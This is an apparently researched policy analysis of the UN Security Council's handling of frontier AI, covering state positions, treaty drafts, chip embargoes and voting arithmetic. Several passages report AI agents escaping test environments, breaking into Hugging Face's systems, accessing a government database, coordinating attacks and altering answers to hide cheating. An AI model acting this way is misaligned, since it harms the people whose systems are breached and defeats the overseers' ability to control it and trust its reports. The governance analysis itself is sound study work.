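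By the next formal meeting, an open debate that South Korea held on 24 September 2025, the United States had a new administration and a very different position. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", its delegate said, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He also dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation. Among the elected members, however, Panama urgently called for an international regulatory framework, Sierra Leone wanted global governance to restrain a few powerful countries and companies, and Greece's prime minister urged the Council to "govern the age of AI" as it had once responded to nuclear weapons.

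Council members have also discussed AI informally. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists two Arria-formula meetings, which individual members host outside the Council's official programme. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one in December 2023 on hate speech and disinformation. Greece, France and South Korea held the other in April 2025 on safe and trustworthy AI. On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to *Aware but Unwired*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

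On the last day of 2025, only four of the Council's fifteen members supported a written statement on AI. Slovenia initiated it as its two-year term ended, and France, Denmark and Greece joined. France was the only permanent member to support it; Britain, which had called the first meeting, did not. The signatories recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and said they would continue to follow what AI meant for that role, but they took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes this caution to disagreement among UN members about whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

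None of these meetings appears to have produced a resolution or a presidential statement, a text that the Council's president reads out once all fifteen members have agreed to it. The Council has mentioned technology in texts on other subjects. In 2021, for example, it recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeeping. Even passing references can be contentious. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported on 11 September that negotiations over the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years were tense, partly because of new language on technology.

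Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (March 2026) describes the permanent members as the main obstacle, finding that their divisions had limited agreement on formal texts. The Center on International Cooperation also sees no consensus among the five for a dedicated AI committee or a new agenda item.

The Council has since found a way to keep working on the subject without such a consensus. Security Council Report had recommended an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, and a group of that kind first met on 18 November 2026. It can collect evidence and brief members, but it cannot take decisions for the Council.

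Six days later the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Secretary-General António Guterres told members that they had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) of 24 November. He called for common baselines for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. But Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) shows that he expected this cooperation to grow out of two bodies the General Assembly had created in 2025, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He therefore asked the Council to manage rivalry between states and left the rules for AI mostly to the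 wider UN membership.

### France's case for a Council role

The most important of these meetings so far took place on 23 September 2026. France held the presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a briefing on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control.

Recent events had made those risks less hypothetical. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped their test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests.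 On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

France argued that AI belongs within the Council's remit because it gives more people access to knowledge in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that can be used for peaceful or harmful ends. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) sets out this argument.

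France's argument is cautious, since the Council accepted similar reasoning in Resolution 1540, when it ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and smugglers. But it covers only part of what the briefing was about. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen resembles the non-state actors in that resolution, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been told by anyone to break in. France would need a further argument to bring loss of control within the Council's remit. Whether the Council could treat misuse or loss of control as a threat to the peace under Article 39 is a separate legal question.

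### What the four speakers asked for

Stanciuc reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel, warned the Council that agents from leading companies had broken out of their test environments, worked together to attack computer systems and altered answers to hide their cheating. Bengio said a person who did the same would be committing crimes. He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the three main threats.

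Bengio had also briefed the Council a year earlier, when he said that AI might surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. In 2026 he called the dangers "real and imminent". He responded to the widespread suspicion that companies were exaggerating the risks as marketing by saying that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. The companies had said they would slow down if competition allowed it, and Bengio argued that they can.

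Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with much of the warning. Amodei said poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them with human intentions, monitor them and keep them safe. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had been the victim in July, was more sceptical of the tone. He warned against science-fiction imagery and said the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI.

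All four wanted better information about accidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman wanted fast, accurate reporting, with secure channels for warning governments and the operators of critical infrastructure. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Delangue went furthest and suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents had done.

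Altman and Amodei both asked for common standards for testing frontier models. Amodei also made two proposals closer to arms control. The first was for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was for a way for states to assess what frontier models can do and verify that others are keeping their commitments. Neither side had offered any means of verification in the 2024 votes on space weapons, so a method that worked would be an advance. Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI.

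*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the two chief executives also said countries should set safeguards through the Council. Their reported proposals do not need the Council's powers, because governments could share incident reports and agree on tests voluntarily. No speaker is reported to have asked the Council to bind states that stay out of an agreement. The companies also have their own interests. Common testing standards would be easiest for large developers that already run such tests, and Delangue's call for more open-source AI suits his company, which hosts it.

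### How each permanent member answered

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on behalf of the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Instead, he offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. A year earlier, Kratsios had told the Council that the United States wanted to make American AI the global benchmark and help partners build their own systems on secure American infrastructure, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

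The United States objects to global governance in general, so the sponsors of an AI resolution could not meet the objection by moving the subject to another UN body. Kratsios repeated the objection outside the UN, at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. His position still allows talks, and the United States was discussing AI incidents directly with China in the same week as the briefing.

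China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and cooperation, and for giving development and security equal weight. In 2025, Chinese vice-minister Ma Zhaoxu had urged governments to reach a consensus on global AI governance. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasts China's support for shared global governance with the United States' rejection of it. Such support has been Chinese policy since at least October 2023, when the country's Global AI Governance Initiative backed UN talks on creating an international institution to govern AI.

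However, a state can support a role for the UN without supporting one for the Security Council. In the debate on space weapons, Fu had preferred specialised bodies where all states could take part equally, and China may well take the same position on AI. Neither his reported remarks nor Ma's would limit what Chinese companies may build. China also risks little by making a general call for governance while the United States is certain to refuse.

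Russia was less enthusiastic. Its deputy ambassador said that the first step in reducing the risks was to keep AI under human control, and that each state should decide on those controls at the national level. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language service, Russia also said that dialogue between states had to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. A consensus requirement would let any participating state block a text, which is stricter than the Council's own voting rule. Leaving controls to each state is even harder to reconcile with a Council order, because a general duty on AI would take that choice away from national governments.

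Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the companies' leaders were right and that preventing a disaster "cannot be left to them". He wanted governments to guarantee that AI is safe and that the companies are transparent, and said the large benefits would come only with regulation. But he planned to pursue this through the G20, a group of major economies, rather than the Council. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Miliband promised to use it to seek a single set of global standards. All five permanent members belong to the G20, but it cannot bind its members or any other state.

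France came closest to asking for international law. "The international community must now regulate AI," Barrot said, comparing the moment with the start of the atomic age. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and supervision, and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. He also said developers should not increase AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand, evaluate and control the risks. Taken literally, that would require developers to slow down whenever safety research falls behind, although he is not reported to have proposed a specific limit.

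The five governments therefore differ less over whether to talk than over what the talks may produce.

| | Talks between states | Binding international duties |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Accepts them if they do not lead to global governance | Rejects them |
| China | Supports them, with a role for the UN | Wants consensus on governance; has named no limit |
| Russia | Wants them inclusive, intergovernmental and by consensus | Wants each state to set its own controls |
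| Britain | Supports them, especially in the G20 | Wants global standards; has not said they should be binding |
| France | Supports them, including in the Council | Wants common rules; has not asked for a Chapter VII order |

### What has changed since 2023

The American position has changed most. In 2024, under President Biden, the United States was willing to write international norms on AI. It called a Council meeting on the subject and sponsored a General Assembly resolution. By 2025, under President Trump, it was refusing to let talks lead to such norms, and it has repeatedly attacked the idea of global governance. The change is smaller on binding duties, because the Biden administration also relied on voluntary commitments and never proposed a Council order. Another election could reverse the American position again.

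The American reasoning also seems to have shifted between the two most recent speeches. In 2025 the United States treated existential risk as an ideological fixation. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Kratsios argued that concerns about control did not justify a pause or new global structures. That position leaves more room for negotiation, since a government that accepts that a risk deserves discussion can change its mind about the remedy. But the change in wording is small, and the day before the briefing Trump had said that the United States would reject efforts to control AI while it tried to beat China.

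Britain and France have both moved towards regulation, France further than Britain. In 2025 Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Council that there was "only one way forward", which was resilience, by which he meant learning to use AI and building it safely into society (UK government, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, 2025). A year later Miliband asked for global standards. France's delegate in 2025 mainly praised AI's potential and recalled the Global Partnership on AI, a voluntary forum that France had launched with Canada in 2019, but Barrot later wanted rules.

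Russia at first doubted that the Council should discuss AI. It now sets conditions for dialogue, but those conditions would make a binding result very unlikely. China's position has changed the least of the permanent members'.

*Aware but Unwired* argues that the meetings have more value than the lack of an agreed text would suggest, because governments contribute to customary international law when they keep repeating an idea such as "meaningful human control" in Council debates and Assembly resolutions. This can happen with ideas that nearly everyone accepts, but it is a poor way to establish a limit on frontier AI. Speeches are weak evidence of how states behave, and the United States has repeatedly and publicly said that it rejects global governance. International lawyers would probably count those statements as persistent objection.

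Military AI is a more direct comparison, because governments have tried to turn years of talks on autonomous weapons into binding rules. Guterres told the Council in 2025 that he wanted a legally binding agreement on these weapons by 2026. In the week before the November 2026 debate, about 100 countries tried and failed to open negotiations on one in Geneva.

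## What a binding AI resolution would say and whom it could reach

No government appears to have published a draft of a binding Council resolution on frontier AI, but researchers have written treaty texts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) deals at length with states that refuse to join or that leave. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. It lists an appeal to the Security Council as one of several steps, after trade sanctions and visa bans.

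### A treaty draft with a small role for the Council

The United States and China would lead the agreement and take its main decisions by consensus. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of AI training, and would need approval for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues set the limit cautiously low because nobody knows how large a run would produce a dangerous system.

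Members would respond to outsiders mainly by withholding hardware. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-members, and companies would need authorisation to sell non-members other advanced chips. A state that wanted its own AI chips would have to join. Outsiders could still rent AI chips located in member states, where inspectors would check how the chips were used, but members could end these rentals too.

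If a state pressed ahead anyway, Article XII provides for sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Council. As a last resort, members could sabotage the project with cyber operations, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A version of the article on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders, makes the milder steps compulsory except in emergencies. Both versions require members only to appeal to the Council, not to obtain its approval, so they could attack even after a veto.

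The draft is legally weakest where it justifies force as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Few international lawyers would call training an AI system an armed attack. Members would promise not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but a state outside the treaty would not have promised this, and under Article 103 the Charter's ban on force prevails over any other treaty. Only the Council could clearly authorise a strike, so the Council matters more to this plan than its place on the list suggests.

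A member could leave the treaty on twelve months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. A government that was leaving to race ahead would have little reason to give up its chips first. The Council could order it to give them up, and the order would still bind it after the twelve months ended.

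In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements, including the IAEA and the OPCW, for lessons about AI. They warn that relying on an outside body for enforcement can end in deadlock, as it did over Syria. They leave open how much a future AI institution should do itself and how much the Council or individual states should do.

Whether treaty members need a Security Council resolution probably depends on the measure. They can refuse to sell chips to a holdout state without the Council's help, since states are mostly free to decide what they export. The Council could oblige suppliers outside the treaty to refuse as well. It could also forbid the holdout's AI project, which a treaty cannot do to a state that has not joined.

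The Council would also need someone to report violations to it, as the IAEA did with Iran. Chesterman saw no interest among governments in 2025 in an AI agency nearly as elaborate as the IAEA. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, does not mention an agency. Chesterman also thinks AI is harder to contain than nuclear energy, which depends on specific materials and a well-defined set of techniques.

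There seems to be no published plan for limiting frontier AI that relies mainly on a Council mandate. The closest proposal concerns AI-enabled weapons and would extend or supplement Resolution 1540.

### Whether AI could be a threat to the peace

The Council would have to find a threat to the peace under Article 39 before it could use Chapter VII. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 paper from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, calls the implications of AI for such findings "underdeveloped". It argues that governments designed the Council to respond to identifiable actors and to threats its members could recognise. With AI, the actor may be a private company, and outsiders may be unable to observe how its systems work.

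The open wording of Article 39 leaves room for a resolution on AI, but the Council's choice of which danger to name affects which measures it can justify.

Terrorist misuse would be the easiest AI danger for the Council to name as a threat to the peace, because its members have described the spread of weapons of mass destruction that way since 1992. C4ISRNET's *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix AI and weapons of mass destruction* (2024) reports that representatives of five disarmament bodies discussed in October 2024 how chatbots might help terrorists or rogue states find instructions for such weapons. A finding about misuse would support duties to test models and guard them against theft, but it would be a weaker basis for limiting how capable a government's own AI may become.

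The Council could instead find that one state's project threatens the peace because rivals might attack it before it succeeded. The holdout would reply that the threat came from the rivals planning to attack. That reply has some moral force but little legal force, because under Article 39 the Council can find a threat to the peace without deciding who is to blame.

Loss of control is harder to fit into the Council's practice because nobody would intend the harm. The Council can still find a threat to the peace without a culprit, as it did with the Ebola outbreak in 2014. Ebola had already killed more than two thousand people by then, however, while a finding about superintelligence would rest on a forecast. Pakistan objected to Resolution 1540 on similar grounds, but the Council adopted it even though no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon.

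Security Council Report says the security effects of a new technology may become clear only after people are using it widely, when they are harder to contain, which is a reason to act on forecasts. But Chesterman wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence of harm from AI as visceral as Hiroshima was for nuclear weapons. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not cause mass harm, so a government opposed to a finding could still call the larger danger speculative.

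Sanctions on a named state would also require evidence that its government was responsible, which is often difficult to get for cyberattacks. Security Council Report explains that the accuser must connect the state to the operation, for example by showing that it controlled or funded the attackers, or at least knew of them and tolerated them. A large training run should be easier to attribute, because the data centre is in a country whose government could close it. If an AI system had escaped and was running on servers in many countries, the Council might have no state to name. It would then have to impose a general duty, such as requiring every government to find and shut down copies on its territory.

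### What Resolution 1540 already covers

The Council's existing law covers part of the problem. Resolution 1540 requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from trying to develop biological weapons. A person who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen for an attack therefore falls under the resolution, just as someone working from a textbook would. A company that knowingly helped would probably count as an accomplice. But the resolution does not require states to make AI companies test their models for this danger or refuse dangerous requests.

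Legal opinion is divided on whether the resolution covers AI systems themselves. The resolution also regulates "means of delivery", which it defines as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver the forbidden weapons. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that an autonomous AI system designed for that purpose would qualify, but that dual-use AI seems to fall outside the resolution because a general model has no such purpose.

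Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, rejects even the narrower reading, arguing that AI improves a delivery system but is not one itself, and that states have never treated it as one. Nicolini also denies that AI could count as "related materials", which the resolution requires states to control, because states have always understood the term to mean things like toxins, precursors and specialised equipment.

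The text leaves more room than that, because the resolution's definition of related materials includes technology and covers items on national control lists that "could be used" to design or produce the weapons. A government that put certain biological design models on its control list could plausibly argue that the resolution then required it to control them. This reading would also narrow the gap Punzi describes, since the words "could be used" cover dual-use goods. But the resolution prescribes no common list, so a model might need an export licence in one country and be available to download without restriction in another.

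Punzi would broaden Resolution 1540 to cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction. Nicolini suggests two options. The Council could add AI and autonomous systems to the resolution's definitions, require national laws on AI-enabled weapons and widen the 1540 Committee's mandate. Alternatively, it could adopt a new resolution under which states would control access to cloud-based AI training and set up international oversight of private developers. VCDNP's *UNSCR 1540*, a paper from an arms control centre in Vienna, also notes the challenge from AI but focuses on fully implementing the existing rules.

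Nicolini sees an advantage in amending the old resolution, because states already know it and could avoid the politics of drafting a new one. This is doubtful, because the Council can amend a resolution only by adopting another, which needs the same votes. The task would also then pass to a committee that decides unanimously and struggles to fill its posts.

This proposal is also far from a limit on superintelligence. Nicolini's main example is a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone that may have attacked people in Libya in 2020 without a human operator's decision, although experts dispute this. Rules to keep such drones from militias would do little to restrain a government training the world's most capable AI system in its own data centre. Extending Resolution 1540 would have the same limit, because its ban covers only non-state actors.

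### An illustration: a duty on every state

The two sets of duties below, which no government has proposed, illustrate what the Council would have to write and who would have to act on it.

The first set is modeled on Resolution 1540. It would open with a finding that the uncontrolled development and spread of the most capable AI systems threatens international peace. The thresholds are based on work by Scher and colleagues, who measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

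| "Decides that all States shall ..." | Who would carry it out | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| make it a crime to train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ operations without a licence | Legislators, licensing offices, prosecutors | Electricity use, cloud companies' records, whistleblowers |
| require developers to protect the weights of licensed models from theft and unauthorised transfer | National regulators, AI companies | Security audits, or a stolen copy in use elsewhere |
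| license the export, re-export and transit of AI chips and chip-making equipment | Customs and export-control offices | Chips that left a factory but never reached a declared data centre |
| report each year on licences issued and on every data centre with more than 10,000 H100s' worth of chips | Regulators, foreign ministries | A data centre on satellite images that is missing from the report |

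The figure of 10,000 chips reflects what outsiders could check. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres of about that size from their buildings and power supply. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their own draft would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025), but it relies on national police and inspectors with access to sales records. The Council could ask governments for similar checks but could not confirm that they had made them.

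This text would let a holdout government pass the law, license its own laboratory and report that it had complied. To prevent this, the Council would have to add a duty that Resolution 1540 does not contain: "No State shall conduct, permit or license a training run above a fixed ceiling." It would also have to require access for inspectors, because the holdout's own reports would prove little.

That extra sentence would turn the resolution from a rule about private actors into a limit on governments. It would revive Talmon's objection under Article 26 of the Charter, at least if supporters had presented advanced AI as a weapon. Pakistan accepted Resolution 1540 partly because the resolution left Pakistan's own programme alone and imposed no inspections. A government in a similar position would have much more reason to oppose this text.

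The four duties in the table could still be useful for states with few AI companies, because a foreign developer looking for a country without rules would need a licence everywhere. The duties should also take less work than those under Resolution 1540, since few countries have a data centre large enough to report. However, a country with a busy port would have to train customs officers to recognise AI chips. Scher and colleagues say this is feasible because they have unusually large amounts of fast memory and specialised circuits that phone chips lack.

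### An illustration: sanctions on one holdout

Suppose instead that State X had refused to join the agreement and was building a data centre for a forbidden run. The Council would find that this project threatened the peace and would impose duties on State X and on everyone who dealt with it.

| "Decides that ..." | Who would carry it out | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| State X shall stop the project and give inspectors immediate access to its data centres | The government of State X | Inspectors, or the refusal to admit them |
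| all States shall prevent the supply of AI chips and chip-making equipment to State X, directly or through other countries | Exporting states, customs offices, shipping companies | Serial numbers traced from seized chips to the first buyer |
| all States shall stop companies on their territory from renting AI computing power to State X or anyone acting for it | Cloud companies and the regulators that supervise them | Checks on customers and on the source of payments |
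| all States shall freeze the funds of listed people and companies that work on the project | Banks and finance ministries | Suspicious payments, or a listed company trading under a new name |

The chip embargo would probably do the most harm to the project if it came early. State X would keep the chips it already owned, but AI chips typically last only a few years, so it would gradually lose capacity if it could not replace them. Chip-making equipment lasts longer and could supply a programme for many years, so Scher and colleagues would restrict it more strictly than the chips, even among members.

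If State X rents chips abroad, the host government can see roughly how many it uses and can switch them off. Under a ban on cloud access, the host loses that information and State X has more reason to build in secret. Monitored rental therefore seems better for an outsider that is not attempting a forbidden run, and a complete ban for one that is.

Enforcement would fall on a handful of cloud companies, which could notice a customer that wanted thousands of connected chips. Smaller rentals under many names would be harder to spot. Splitting a training run across such rentals would usually slow it, because chips at separate sites exchange data more slowly, but the run might still succeed.

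Asset freezes would matter less, because a wealthy government could pay its own staff at home in its own currency. A freeze could still make it more expensive to pay smugglers, and a threat to freeze the savings of senior researchers might persuade some to leave.

The Council could also authorise force under Article 42 if these measures failed, which would give the strikes in the draft treaty the legal basis they lack. The Council would need to describe the target precisely, because a data centre used for AI may also run hospital or banking software. Scher and colleagues would limit military action to AI hardware and the facilities that support it, and end it once the danger was over.

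### The states that control the chips

An embargo on chips needs the cooperation of fewer governments than the bans on coal or labour from North Korea did. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia, an American company, designs the great majority of AI chips. In 2025 the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Two or three companies, the largest of them South Korean, dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips use.

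If the governments of the countries where these companies are based all blocked sales to a holdout, the holdout could not easily find other suppliers. But those governments could coordinate without the Council, as the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do on nuclear exports. A Council order would add most by binding the countries that smugglers move chips through and any supplier country that wanted to sell to the holdout anyway.

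China is the most important potential supplier outside this group. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that it had an emerging chip industry, which already made some notable AI chips. If China did not enforce an embargo, the holdout would turn to Chinese sellers, and China might gain a new ally. If China cooperated, the holdout would have almost no other suppliers.

Taiwan makes most of the AI chips but is not a member of the UN, and Article 25 of the Charter binds only members. In 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. The UN treats Taiwan as a province of China, so on that view an order to China covers the island, but the Chinese government has no officials there to enforce it. Article 2(6) requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles where peace requires it. Lawyers disagree about whether this can bind non-members, and the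 article refers to states, while China denies that Taiwan is one.

In practice, Taiwan has good reasons to comply. It halted trade with North Korea in September 2017, after the Council tightened its sanctions. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as another precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. The Council could simply not mention Taiwan and let Taiwan's government declare that it would follow the resolution.

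Other states also have influence over TSMC, since it cannot make its most advanced chips without Dutch machines and American technology. A Council order to the Netherlands and the United States could therefore forbid them to supply chip factories that broke the embargo. The order would work as long as TSMC depended on foreign equipment. It would not settle who should inspect the factories, because China would object to any procedure that treated Taiwan as a state, and Taiwan would not accept Chinese inspectors acting as its government.

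### Copied models and cheaper training

A chip embargo can slow the training of a new model but cannot recall an existing one. Nicolini points out that a government can lock up uranium, but people can copy or leak an AI model anywhere in the world at very little cost. If a developer has already published a model's weights, a duty to secure them comes too late. A holdout that stole a leading model's weights could skip the expensive training run and would need only enough chips to use the model, which may be far fewer than training requires.

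The draft treaty partly addresses this by setting a lower limit, 10²³ operations, for further training of existing models, but it mostly leaves their ordinary use alone. Scher and colleagues say that this works only if governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards they would also have to control its use. The Council would then have to order every state to police what people run on computers they already have, which is much more intrusive than licensing a few large data centres.

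The computing power needed to train a system to a given level of ability also falls to a third each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a system that took 10²⁴ operations to train in 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10²² four years later. A system whose training the draft forbids today could then be matched by a run close to the size it leaves unmonitored. Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but after two years of progress they could produce an equally capable system in less than three months. A sudden advance could shorten this further. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold on its own.

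A numerical limit written into a resolution would therefore go out of date quickly. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. A Council committee that had to decide unanimously would be too slow. The Council could instead require states to follow limits set and updated by a technical body, much as it made the OPCW's timetable binding on Syria in 2013. But Syria had just joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government outside the AI agreement would object, as India did in 2004, to taking on rules from a treaty it had refused to sign.

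Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and monitor where they work. Such a Council order would ask every state to punish people for developing or publishing ideas, and many governments would reject that on grounds of free expression. A breach by a small team with ordinary computers would be very hard to detect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement might not survive a new method that needed far fewer chips. An embargo on State X would then have little effect, and the Council would have to rely on State X's own government to stop the work.

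## Could an AI resolution pass?

A binding resolution on AI would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. The United States and China could each veto it, and they would lose the most from a strict limit. The Council's earlier attempts to bind states give some idea of when permanent members allow such resolutions to pass and what they achieve.

| Case | Target's treaty status | Type of duty | Burden on permanent members | Deal before the vote | For, against, abstaining | Compliance |
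|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 1998 | Outside the NPT | Mostly requests | None | Among the five, without the targets | 15, 0, 0 | No more tests, but larger arsenals |
| Resolution 1373, 2001: all states | Only four in the financing treaty | General duty | Light | Among the five, within two days | 15, 0, 0 | Many laws, uneven enforcement |
| Resolution 1540, 2004: all states | India, Israel and Pakistan outside the NPT | General duty, on non-state actors | Light; arsenals untouched | Among the five, over months | 15, 0, 0 | Most states reported; controls patchy |
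| North Korea, 2006–17 | Had announced its withdrawal from the NPT | Country sanctions | Lost trade, mostly China's | Among the five, without the target | 15, 0, 0 each time | Exports collapsed, arsenal grew |
| Iran, 2006–10 | In the NPT | Country sanctions | Some lost arms sales | Among the five, without the target | 12 to 15 in favour | Kept enriching |
| Syria, 2013 | Had just joined the chemical weapons treaty | Order to one state | None | US and Russia, then Syria | 15, 0, 0 | Gave up 1,300 tonnes, hid part |
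| Iran, 2015 | In the NPT | Sanctions lifted on conditions | Lost the power to block their return | With Iran | 15, 0, 0 | Kept the limits until 2019 |
| Space weapons draft, 2024 | Russia in the Outer Space Treaty | Request | Russia's alleged weapon | None | 13, 1, 1 (vetoed) | Not adopted |

No permanent member accepted a limit on its own weapons in any of the adopted texts. The United States and the Soviet Union did limit their nuclear forces from 1972 onwards, but through treaties with each other. A Council order that capped American or Chinese AI would be new.

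A unanimous Council vote does not mean the target will comply. All fifteen members voted for the resolutions on India, Pakistan and North Korea, and all three countries went on to build more weapons. The Council had more success with Syria in 2013 and Iran in 2015, which had both accepted terms before the vote.

There are exceptions. China voted in 2017 to ban most of its own trade with North Korea, so a permanent member will sometimes restrict its own trade if it thinks a resolution makes it safer. Iran accepted the nuclear deal in 2015, but the deal still failed after the United States left it. Eight cases are too few to prove a rule, and governments often drop a draft when they expect it to fail, so a list of votes makes agreement look easier than it is.

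### Counting to nine

How much the elected members matter depends on how many permanent members vote in favour and how many merely abstain.

| Permanent members in favour, with none against | Elected votes needed | Elected members who could block |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 4 of 10 | 7 |
| Three, with the United States and China abstaining | 6 of 10 | 5 |
| None | 9 of 10 | 2 |

Seven elected members can block a draft just by abstaining, a power diplomats sometimes call a "sixth veto". The governments that hold this power change every January. Greece and Panama, which asked the Council for international rules on AI in 2025, leave at the end of 2026. So does Pakistan, which led the criticism of Resolution 1540 during an earlier term.

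Of the four kinds of AI resolution considered here, one aimed only at non-state actors would be the easiest to pass. Resolution 1540 won all fifteen votes, and a similar text on AI would let every government, including any that stayed outside the treaty, keep its own AI programme. The United States would have to drop or work around its objection to global governance of AI. It might do so for a narrow text on AI and biological weapons, since Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that he would lead an effort to enforce the 1972 treaty banning those weapons. The resolution would benefit large companies that already test and guard their models, and hurt developers that publish their models' weights, such as the Chinese company Zhipu. It would also burden small states with another set of laws to write.

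The permanent members would gain most from a limit on every state except themselves, and all five might vote for it. They would still need four elected members to accept an indefinite restriction that the five had escaped. In 2004 the United States could not find nine votes to renew a much smaller exemption, which shielded its personnel from the International Criminal Court. States without nuclear weapons did accept an unequal bargain in the NPT, but they joined by choice, and the treaty promised them peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament talks in return. Cheap access to leading AI models might win over four governments with no AI industry. Middle powers such as South Korea and India, which have the talent to compete, would lose out. Many of the 188 states under the limit might not enforce it.

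If the limit also covered the permanent members, most elected members would have little to lose, and nearly all ten might vote for it. Britain and France would probably follow. American and Chinese companies would bear most of the cost, so their governments would decide the result. They would also have to settle whether the limit covered military systems. The NYU Center on International Cooperation expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist rules on it. But a military exemption would be hard to police when the same model can serve military and civilian purposes.

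Even a joint American and Chinese draft could fail, because Russia also has a veto. A cap would do Russia little harm and would stop the countries leading in AI from pulling further ahead. But Russia could still demand a concession in return for its vote, as it did over Iran, when the sponsors exempted the power station Russia was building at Bushehr.

Sanctions on one named holdout would need the same nine votes, and the target's friends among the elected members could not block them alone. Brazil and Turkey voted against the Iran sanctions in 2010, but the sanctions passed. The outcome would depend on whether one of the five permanent members protected the target. China would probably veto a chip embargo if it had no agreement with the United States, because it would see the embargo as American trade policy carried out through the UN. If the two countries did have an agreement, both would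 want to stop a third country from overtaking them. Sanctions would hurt the target and the companies that supplied it, and would benefit every government that had kept to the limit.

### A Council that agrees less often

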